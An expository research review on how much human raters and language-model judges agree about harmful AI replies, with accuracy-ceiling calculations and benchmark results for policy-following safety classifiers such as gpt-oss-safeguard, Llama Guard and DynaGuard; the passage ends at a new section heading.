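Web research should work best for harms that many organisations have already written about, such as violence and self-harm. For emotional dependence, a search could turn up general advice on healthy chatbot use and perhaps a few published policies, but it couldn't settle whether to flag a reply that agrees to keep a grieving user company every evening. The developer has to decide that and write it into the policy, because a classifier can't infer it from the name of the harm.

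## Studies of how far people agree about harm

Even when a company's policy covers a case like the grieving user, the people who label replies may interpret the policy differently, and then no classifier can match all of them. Alfayez and Binkhonain could only infer such disagreement when they attributed 60% of the shared errors to subjective annotation. Researchers can measure it directly by having several people rate the same AI replies.

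### Refusals are easier to judge than harm

Raters agree most when they can check the answer against the text. For *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), two people marked AI replies to 200 prompts as refusal or compliance. They had little room for opinion, since any usable harmful help counted as compliance, even after a warning. For *Code Red!* (2025), three of its authors discussed the labels, wrote extra explanations and chose examples before grading 1,000 AI replies about programming on a four-step scale of harm.

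*WildGuard* (2024) offers a fairer comparison between questions, because it collected three people's answers to every question for the same 1,725 prompts and replies. They agreed much more on whether a reply was a refusal than on whether it was harmful.

The effects of a text are also hard to judge. The annotators for *HarmPot* (2024) estimated how much harm a social media post could cause offline. Their agreement was very low in the first round. The researchers then merged overlapping categories, added some new ones and clarified the guidelines, and agreement doubled in the second round.

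| Question | Source | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful is this reply about programming? | *Code Red!* | 3 | 0.95 |
| Does this reply refuse or comply? | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | 2 | 0.89 |
| Does this reply refuse? | *WildGuard* | 3 | 0.72 |
| Is this prompt harmful? | *WildGuard* | 3 | 0.55 |
| Is this reply harmful? | *WildGuard* | 3 | 0.50 |
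| How much offline harm could this post cause? | *HarmPot* | 3 | 0.25, then 0.53 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa where there were two raters, and Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha where there were three. These measures are only roughly comparable.

Agreement can depend as much on which items people rate as on the question they are asked. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of AI replies on a five-point scale and reached an alpha of 0.80. They disagreed most often about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer. The prompts were attempts to provoke harmful output, and many replies were probably either plain refusals or obviously harmful.

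By contrast, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, looked for difficult items. They took prompts from WildGuard's data to which their own classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Annotators wrote down what they thought the user wanted and then judged whether the prompt was harmful. Their kappa was 0.55, and their labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts. Selecting prompts this way also picks out oddly labelled ones, so the 72% is a poor measure of the whole dataset's quality.

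Fewer studies directly compare agreement across categories of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.70 for health misinformation, but 0.61 for political manipulation and for gender and caste discrimination, and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. This fits the idea that people and models agree better on content they can check. But the annotators reviewed only 5% of the data, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

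A low kappa can also mean just that one label is rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared language models acting as judges. In the category "operational misuse", the model Gemma gave the same safety label as the other judges about 85% of the time, yet its kappa was 0.02 because nearly all the labels were the same. In "violence and extremism", its kappa was 0.64. The same problem would arise if people labeled a random sample of ordinary replies for emotional dependence, since almost every label would be "no".

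Some high agreement figures come from easier tasks. Two annotators of Arabic prompts for *SalamahBench* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.84 on the category of harm, but they only had to confirm or reject a proposed category. The figure also covers only prompts that both had already judged harmful.

### More than 100 raters per conversation

With two or three raters per item, it is hard to tell a careless answer from a minority view. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the US rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In each conversation, another person had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of policy. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of them.

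The raters disagreed a great deal. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for this dataset, similar to the values for datasets on toxicity (0.27) and offensiveness (0.29) but lower than the value for one on politeness (0.44). Carelessness probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast, but Xu and colleagues list all 123.

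Each conversation also had a label from a trust and safety expert, which five other experts checked. The expert label differed from the majority vote of the ordinary raters in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Inconsistency alone would have produced a more even split, so the experts seem to have applied a stricter standard, which isn't surprising, since they write the guidelines for other raters. A classifier that followed the majority of ordinary raters would therefore miss many conversations that the company's own experts consider unsafe.

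These percentages would be lower for everyday conversations, because Aroyo and colleagues picked provocative conversations and aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe labels.

Raters' backgrounds explain little of their disagreement. Xu and colleagues found only a weak link between demographics and ratings in this dataset. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the US rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Personal traits such as age, education and moral values explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The features of the prompts explained 27%. So a developer can't expect to remove most of the disagreement by recruiting raters from one group.

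Li and colleagues also found that prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while signs of psychological or social harm were associated with lower ones. Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper parts of the harm range. Emotional dependence is a psychological harm that usually builds up gradually, so many raters may consider a single reply that encourages it harmless.

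### Clinicians disagree about mental health replies

Experts might agree more than the public does. OpenAI's October 2025 account is the most relevant evidence because it includes emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies that GPT-5 and earlier models gave in difficult conversations, and judged whether each was desirable. For emotional reliance, they compared 507 replies and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

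OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but reports neither a kappa nor a separate agreement rate for emotional reliance. If the experts found half of the replies undesirable, the overall agreement rate of 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they found only a fifth undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. The question was also broader than a screen for emotional reliance requires, since a reply can be poor without encouraging dependence.

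Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, investigated why such experts disagree. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, likelihood of harm, and boundaries (how clearly the reply stated the limits of an AI). Before rating, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other replies.

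Agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, below the common minimum of 0.40. It is also low when the replies are much alike, so it may overstate the disagreement somewhat.

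The figure for boundaries was low because two psychiatrists followed clear but different rules. One gave 92% of the replies a score of 2, and said in an interview that only replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional, had earned a high score. The other was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such differences, because they come from different clinical philosophies. That is true if the aim is to find out which psychiatrist is right, but a company could adopt either rule as its policy, and both psychiatrists could probably apply it.

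The type of risk made less difference. Ratings differed from one another by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for replies about ADHD. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the 1.69-point gap between two psychiatrists' average ratings on boundaries. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score on the two harm scales is good or bad, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about quality also saw the most harm.

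Raters can disagree sharply about how well a chatbot handles suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared clinicians' ratings of chatbot replies with those of a GPT-4o judge using the same rubric. They disagreed 232 times. In about a fifth of these cases, the most common kind of disagreement, a clinician chose "best practice" and GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm".

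### Asking for opinions or asking for a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people label data according to their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply somebody else's rule. It argues that many datasets are of limited use because their creators never chose between the two, so the labels neither show the range of people's views nor consistently reflect one view.

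One study compared three ways of instructing annotators, using 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts. One group of 20 answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
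|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters giving their own opinions, and both groups tended to be divided over the same posts. People apparently fell back on their own idea of hate speech when the definition didn't settle a case. The working definition of emotional dependence is also a single sentence, so raters who get nothing else will probably give their own opinions. This was a small experiment on one subject, but the guidelines made a very large difference.

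How a developer should respond to a split vote therefore depends on what the raters were asked to do. Suppose 12 of 20 people label a reply as encouraging dependence and eight don't. If the developer asked for their opinions, the finding is that about 40% of such people see nothing wrong with the reply, and more instructions would only hide that. If the developer asked them to apply a policy, either some raters misapplied it or it doesn't cover the case, so the developer should train the raters or add a sentence to the policy.

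OpenAI's clinicians are hard to place in this scheme. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired behaviour but doesn't say how closely the clinicians had to follow them, so their disagreement could come from gaps in the guides or from different professional opinions. The automated tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are clearly prescriptive, since language models grade replies against company policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. The updated model passed 97.6% of these tests. Clinicians could still disagree on about a quarter of replies, because some may think a reply is poor even if it complies with the policy.

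Detailed guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn, and even the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators had in 2021 couldn't cover every case. High agreement among raters also doesn't show that a rule is good, because they could consistently apply a policy that overlooks a harm many users care about.

### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits the score of even the best possible classifier. Suppose a share $p$ of raters would call a reply harmful. A classifier that flags the reply agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability $p$, and one that doesn't flag it agrees with probability $1-p$. The best it can do is to side with the majority. Over $n$ replies, the highest expected accuracy against one random rater is

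$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

If all raters agree on 70 of 100 replies and split 60/40 on the other 30, the highest expected accuracy for a classifier scored against one rater's labels is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 88%. If a classifier scores 80%, disagreement among raters can explain at most 12 of its 20 percentage points of error.

The ceiling is slightly higher if the gold label is a majority vote of three raters. On a 60/40 reply, three random raters side with the larger group with probability

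$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

This gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.648, or about 89%. With 101 raters it would be about 99%, even though people disagree just as much. Majority labels in a dataset can therefore hide how much people disagree about the task.

Few studies publish $p$ for each item, but many report how often two raters agree. Two random raters agree on an item with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If $A$ is the average of this over all items, the ceiling must lie in the range

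$$A\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

At the 71% agreement OpenAI reported, the ceiling on a classifier's expected agreement with one rater would be between 71% and 82%, and at 77% it would be between 77% and 87%. The ceiling is at the lower end of the range if raters are unanimous on some items and evenly divided on the rest, and at the upper end if every item is equally contested. Instructions can change the ceiling substantially: in the Twitter experiment, it was at most 85% when raters gave their opinions and at least 94% when they followed detailed guidelines.

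*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement of 0.46 among HateXplain's annotators, so disagreement probably accounts for some of the low scores on that dataset. But that figure alone isn't enough to calculate how far disagreement limits accuracy, and a limit on accuracy doesn't translate directly into one on macro-F1.

The calculation also assumes that each label comes from a random member of the group. If one person labels everything, a classifier can learn that person's habits. A program that always answered 2 would have matched the strict psychiatrist's boundary scores 92% of the time, far more often than the other psychiatrists did.

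When a harm is rare, disagreement about it barely lowers the highest accuracy a classifier can reach. Suppose everyone agrees that 980 of 1,000 replies are harmless, and 60% of raters consider each of the other 20 harmful. The highest possible accuracy is 99.2%. But if a classifier flags exactly those 20, a randomly chosen reviewer will reject 40% of the flags on average, and no other selection of replies would give higher precision. A developer who sees a precision of 60% might spend weeks trying to improve a classifier that already does as well as the raters' disagreement allows.

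### Can language models predict disagreement?

Collecting ten or more opinions on every reply is expensive, so it would help if a language model could estimate $p$ and pick out the contested replies. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested such estimates on hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared asking models what share of annotators would choose a label with asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. Asking for the share worked better in nearly all comparisons.

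One test measured how well the models predicted which items people disagree about. For an item with share $p$, the variance of the labels is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when people are evenly split. The researchers correlated the variance implied by each model's estimate of $p$ with the actual variance. Without examples in the prompt, the best language model reached a correlation of 0.46 on hate speech and 0.23 on chatbot preferences. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of human ratings, reached 0.55 on hate speech but only 0.02 on chatbot preferences.

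Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step usually improved their estimates. But the DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, did worse than the ordinary models. On the most contested items, they lost 82% of the comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped them. In a sample of explanations, those from the R1 models mostly described all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while those from the ordinary model described people with different backgrounds. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

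The errors were large on the contested items, where between a third and half of the annotators had chosen the less common label. A program that always answered "50%" would have been off by at most 17 percentage points on these items. Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were off by 22 to 26 points on average, and the ordinary models with step-by-step reasoning by 19 to 24. The comparison favors the program, which is built for contested items, but it shows that the models often failed to identify an item as contested.

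Assuming that everyone follows the guidelines in the same way is a weakness when predicting opinions, but it may well be an advantage when applying a single written policy, because the developer wants one consistent reading.

Other attempts have also had limited success. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) told four small open models to consider several perspectives before judging hate speech, offensive language and abuse. This improved their predictions of the majority label, but they were still poor at reproducing individual annotators' labels. On the *PluriHarms* prompts, GPT-4.1's predictions of people's ratings were off by 26 points out of 100 on average. Showing it 100 of a person's ratings reduced the error to 20 points. WildGuard's yes/no labels were off by 40 points and its probabilities by 36, compared with 39 for random guesses. The yes/no labels probably did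 badly because most of the prompts were borderline, which they can't express.

### Using models to find doubtful labels

Language models can also help check labels that people have assigned. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a text and its gold label among the examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. If the model gave a different label even though it could have copied the gold one, the researchers treated the gold label as doubtful and the model's answer as a possible correction.

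Including a label in the prompt should make the model more likely to give that label, and the effect should be strong enough that the model repeats any label that is at all plausible to it. The method should therefore reject fewer labels than simply comparing them with the model's own first answer would. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, the larger models copied most gold labels but far fewer random ones. When the prompt contained a random label, their answers were closer to the original gold label than to the random one.

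The main objection to this method is that it may replace minority views with the model's own. It relies on what the model already considers plausible, so it may reject an unusual but sincere judgement. Chochlakis and colleagues share this concern and checked whether the models accepted the labels of individual annotators. The models accepted these more often than majority labels, which suggests that combining votes can produce labels that make little sense. This result is reassuring about the annotators in those datasets, but it doesn't cover groups who weren't among them. The model also isn't told why a person chose a label.

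Chochlakis and colleagues also found that smaller models did better on the corrected datasets. This is weaker evidence that the corrections are right when they include the test labels. A language model's labels are likely to be more uniform than people's, and uniform labels are easier to predict even when they are wrong.

The method can also flag a label as an error when it follows an unstated convention. Belay and colleagues describe such a convention in AfriHate, a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages. In five of the languages, when four annotators split two against two, the final label was "hate". A model that isn't given this rule may well reject some of those labels, although the dataset's creators intended them.

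*CourtGuard* (2026) found similar cases when it examined why a system that reads written policies had disagreed with WildGuard's labels. Many of the disagreements were not annotation mistakes. In some, the reply refused at first but then gave harmful help, so the label depended on whether the question was about refusal or harm. Others were borderline cases that the two sets of rules treated differently. Overwriting the gold labels in such cases would replace one rule with another without anyone having decided to. It is safer to use the disagreements to choose which labels people should review, ideally with the original annotators' reasons in front of them.

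## Tests of models that apply a written harm policy

A company that writes detailed guidelines for its raters can also give the guidelines to a language model. Several developers now train models specifically to apply written policies. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict, often after working through the rules in writing.

In the screen for emotional dependence, the policy might require the model to flag replies that present the assistant as a substitute for other people, and to pass replies that offer sympathy and suggest calling a friend. If a reply disparages the user's friends, the model might reason that the reply breaks the rule about substitutes and output "violation". To exempt role-play later, the developer adds a sentence to the policy and reruns the same model without retraining it.

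Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, describe how such training works. Each training example has a set of rules $r$, a conversation $x$ and a label $y$ that says whether the conversation breaks any of the rules. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(r,x,y)}\left[\log P_\theta(y\mid r,x)\right]$$

The model has to predict the label from both the rules and the conversation. If the training policies are varied enough, it should learn to apply whatever rules it receives instead of memorising one list of harms.

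Models that apply a written harm policy have learned from thousands of labels for other policies, so a test on a new policy measures how well that training transfers.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI made them by training its general gpt-oss models to reason from a policy the user supplies.

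In OpenAI's internal test, the model receives several policies at once and classifies each text under all of them. A text counts as correct only if every verdict matches its gold label. With $n$ texts and $K$ policies, multi-policy accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{ik}=y_{ik}\right]$$

The larger model's score of 46.3% is consistent with much higher accuracy on each policy, because the measure requires the model to be right under every policy at once. A model with independent errors would get about the same score if it was right 92.6% of the time under each of ten policies, or 86% of the time under each of five. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used.

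| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Training on policies raised multi-policy accuracy by 12 to 14 points but raised F1 on the two public datasets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. The strict scoring explains part of this difference. With ten policies, multi-policy accuracy would rise from 32.5% to 46.3% if accuracy on each policy improved by only about three points.

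The public datasets test familiar harms. The 2022 moderation set covers categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, and ToxicChat consists of people's queries to a chatbot. *UniGuard* classes both as tests of user prompts, not AI replies. It reports that Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 78.8 and 74.7 on them. A policy-reading model many times larger scored four or five points higher, though the two set-ups may not be comparable. The internal test is harder to interpret, since OpenAI doesn't describe its texts or say whether the same policies appeared in training.

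The gold labels in the 2022 test date from that year, but OpenAI gave the models its current internal policies, one of which it adapted to account for later changes. Wherever else the company has since changed what counts as a violation, a model that follows the current policy correctly loses points.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison. Some tasks may need far fewer labels, since a small model trained on 500 beat the prompted Jev on LifeTox. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy, so reviewers should check each flag against the policy itself.

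### Bluesky's policy on real posts

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of how models apply a platform's actual rules. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images, and gave up to 3,014 words of policy to language models that can also process images. The posts came from people, and most of the harms were not new. The ten labels were pornography, sexually suggestive content, sexual cartoons, nudity, self-harm, graphic media, intolerance, rudeness, threats and "other unsafe".

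The policy given to the models had three parts: a short description of each label, Bluesky's community guidelines with the reasons for moderating, and detailed rules on scope and exceptions. Because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, the researchers had Claude Sonnet reconstruct most of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels.

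Two of the researchers labelled every post and a third settled their disagreements. After a trial round in which they wrote extra rules for difficult cases, such as artistic nudity and figurative talk of violence, the two labellers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. The table gives the models' F1 scores for classifying posts as "safe" or "unsafe" when given the full policy.

| 1,000 posts of each kind | Unsafe according to people | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | GPT-5.6 Terra | Bluesky's own system |
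|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Similar to those, but unlabelled | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

None of the three models flagged any of another 1,000 posts from news media, universities and other organisations, all of which people had judged safe. Bluesky's system scores zero in the middle row because the researchers chose only posts that it had left unlabelled.

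The random posts are the closest to what a screen would face, but the results on them depend on very few unsafe posts. The reported precision, recall and flagging rates are consistent with 24 unsafe posts among 988 scored. Gemini and Gemma each found 16 of the 24, but Gemini raised 13 false alarms and Gemma raised 22. The difference between their F1 scores, 0.60 and 0.52, therefore comes from Gemma's nine extra false alarms. The 95% interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 47% to 82%. Bluesky's own system found three of the 24 and raised no false alarms, which suggests that Bluesky had set it to flag only very clear cases.

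Detailed rules helped mainly by making the models flag fewer posts. With only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. About 95% of Gemma's verdicts on random posts were the same with or without the detailed rules, but the few dozen that changed largely determined the score because the sample had only 24 unsafe posts.

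### Where the models went wrong

Majumdar and colleagues report where errors and disagreements occurred, but not an accuracy for each label. Rudeness was the most troublesome label. In the tests that gave ten models labelled examples in the prompt, it accounted for 2,470 of the 5,707 false alarms on random posts. The researchers themselves disagreed most about rudeness, intolerance and threats.

Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen3.5, usually gave the same label to the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Their disagreements were often about how explicit sexual content was, or whether a rude post was unsafe at all. One post says that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labeled it a threat and cited the rule against promoting violence. Qwen labeled it safe and cited the rule that allows provocative political opinions. The policy contains both rules but doesn't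 specify which takes precedence.

Two of the researchers then judged independently which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.27), so people also seem to disagree about many of these cases. But when Gemma called a post "sexual" and Qwen called it "porn", they preferred Gemma's choice 89% of the time. A sentence in the policy about the boundary between these two labels would probably remove many of the disagreements about sexual content but few of those about rudeness.

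Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each verdict. Gemma never cited half of the 177 rules, but many of the rules concern matters outside the nine harms that these posts covered, such as spam, copyright and ban evasion.

### Instructions compared with examples

In the same study, the researchers tried replacing the detailed rules with past moderation decisions. The prompt kept the short label descriptions and added ten posts for each of the nine harm labels, plus ten safe posts. The researchers chose these examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how similar they were to the post under review.

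The table compares the full policy with typical examples on the random posts. The counts follow from the reported rates.

| Model | Guidance | Unsafe posts found, of 24 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
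| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that examples bring no gain over instructions. That is true for F1, but examples may still help someone running a screen. With examples, Gemma found six more unsafe posts but raised 26 more false alarms, and GPT-5.6 found seven more but raised 25 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if people review every flag and a missed case is serious. A lower cut-off with the written policy might have achieved the same thing, but the study didn't test one.

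Part of Gemma's gain may come from the set-up, which gave each post three chances to be flagged. The examples were too long for one prompt, so the researchers ran the open models three times per post, once each for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and flagged the post if any run flagged it.

Choosing the examples most similar to the post worked worst. Averaged over ten models, it produced false alarms on 28.7% of safe random posts, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite with reports of political violence, where similar examples helped a great deal. The mix of labels probably explains the difference. Every Bluesky prompt had ten examples for each harm and only ten safe ones, so it paired a harmless post with 90 similar posts that Bluesky had moderated. Mishra and colleagues took the most similar reports regardless of label.

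The examples also made labelling slower and more expensive. Gemma processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about ten with typical examples. Labelling the whole benchmark with GPT-5.6 cost $63 with the policy and $2,001 with the examples. Google's safety filter sometimes blocked requests to Gemini, a hosted model. With examples in the prompt, it blocked 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated. A screen built on such a model needs a way to handle blocked posts, which may include some of the worst ones.

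### Llama Guard with another platform's categories

Llama Guard is a family of safety classifiers that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, but users can replace that list in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 with its own categories and with Bluesky's, and compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general model they treat as its base.

| Model | Categories in the prompt | Unsafe random posts found, of 24 | False alarms | F1 |
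|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |

Replacing Llama Guard's categories helped, but it still did much worse than Scout, the general model. It often missed targeted insults and nudity, even though the prompt defined both. The researchers attribute this to training on a fixed list of categories. Size could also explain some of the gap, since Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion in total.

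They also tested Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter safety model trained to accept different policies. It found 23 of the 24 unsafe posts but flagged a third of all random posts, and its F1 was 0.13. Shieldstral answers a separate question for each of the ten labels, and the researchers flagged a post if any answer reached 0.5. Each question adds another chance of a false alarm, so a higher cut-off might have helped a lot.

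### Rules that were not in the training data

Bluesky's categories overlap heavily with the harms that safety models are already trained to detect. Hoover and colleagues' DynaBench dataset is a better test of unfamiliar rules, because none of the rules in its test set appear in the training data. The test set has 543 conversations between users and chatbots, with a median of ten rules each. Language models wrote the conversations, so the texts are AI outputs, but the exchanges are simulated.

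Most of the rules are not about harm in the usual sense. The training rules include "Do not give discounts" and an instruction to accept returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 13.1 on the test set, using a custom category called "Policy Violations" that covered all the rules. A fixed-category safety classifier evidently can't check arbitrary rules, but this result is weaker evidence about how it would handle a new kind of harm, which would at least resemble the harms it was trained on.

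To measure transfer in both directions, Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a general model, on either safety data or DynaBench, then tested each version on DynaBench and on WildGuard's AI replies.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | F1 on WildGuard (harmful replies) | F1 on DynaBench (new rules) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Labels for known harms | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench rules | 68.0 | 75.4 |
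| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Training on known harms did little to improve performance on new rules, but training on thousands of mostly commercial rules raised performance on harmful replies by 27 points. That was 70% of the gain from training on harm labels, and it left the model 12 points behind the version that had those labels. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the developer's situation, because the model learned to detect a type of violation that its added training didn't label.

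The low starting score of 41.0 may make the improvement look larger than it is. Other researchers got 78.9 from Qwen3-4B on WildGuard's test set, though they counted an item as unsafe if either the prompt or the reply was harmful. Some of the 27-point gain may come from learning how to handle this kind of task rather than learning to judge harm.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar limit for images. LlavaGuard was designed to follow policies, but it can't recognise harmful categories outside its predefined list. The paper also notes a serious lack of benchmarks for policies that differ from a model's training data.

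### Policies for web agents

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark built from logs of an AI agent using websites. The logs record actions such as clicks and form entries, not replies to a user. GPT-4o drafted rules for the logs, such as not clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. Another language model did most of the labelling. People who relabelled 287 items agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time.

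| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.4% | 0.595 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 55.6% | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 0.877 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 0.888 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, trained on the benchmark | 90.1% | 0.876 |

Llama Guard's F1 is worthless here. About 42.4% of the items are violations, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.424, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

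$$\frac{2\times0.424\times1}{0.424+1}\approx0.596$$

Llama Guard 4 did almost exactly that, but the good general models matched the labels about as often as people did, without training on the benchmark. The task is much easier than judging emotional dependence because the rules are concrete and the log shows whether the agent followed them. Labels from a language model may also be easier for other language models to match.

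PolicyGuard-4B was trained on the same kind of rules. To test it on new ones, Wen and colleagues left one type of website out of training at a time, and accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 90.8%. But rules about confirming clicks on a shopping site are much like rules about confirming clicks elsewhere, so the new rules differed fairly little from those in training.

In *UniGuard*, researchers trained Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, on 1,000 safety cases that they had rewritten as prompts, replies, conversations and agent logs. The training data contained no policies of the kind used in PolicyGuardBench, yet F1 on that benchmark rose from 4.26 to 64.78. The improvement is smaller than it appears, because a program that flagged everything would score about 60.

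Adding policies to the training data then raised the model's score on PolicyGuardBench to 70.26, but barely changed its scores on DynaBench (74.93 to 75.32) and ATBench, which tests for unsafe behaviour in agent logs (66.40 to 66.54). The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, so the model seems to have learned more about that benchmark's rules than about following policies in general.

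This fits the DynaGuard result if the variety of rules matters more than their number. Hoover and colleagues used about 5,000 rules on subjects as different as returns and religion, while PolicyGuardBench's rules all concern what an agent may do on a website. The two experiments used different models and amounts of data, so this explanation is a guess.

Scores for the same model also vary a lot between papers. *UniGuard* reports an F1 of 59 for DynaGuard-4B on PolicyGuardBench, while *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports 77, probably because the prompts and settings differed. A difference of a few points between models tested in different papers therefore means very little.

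### Deleting the rule that a reply breaks

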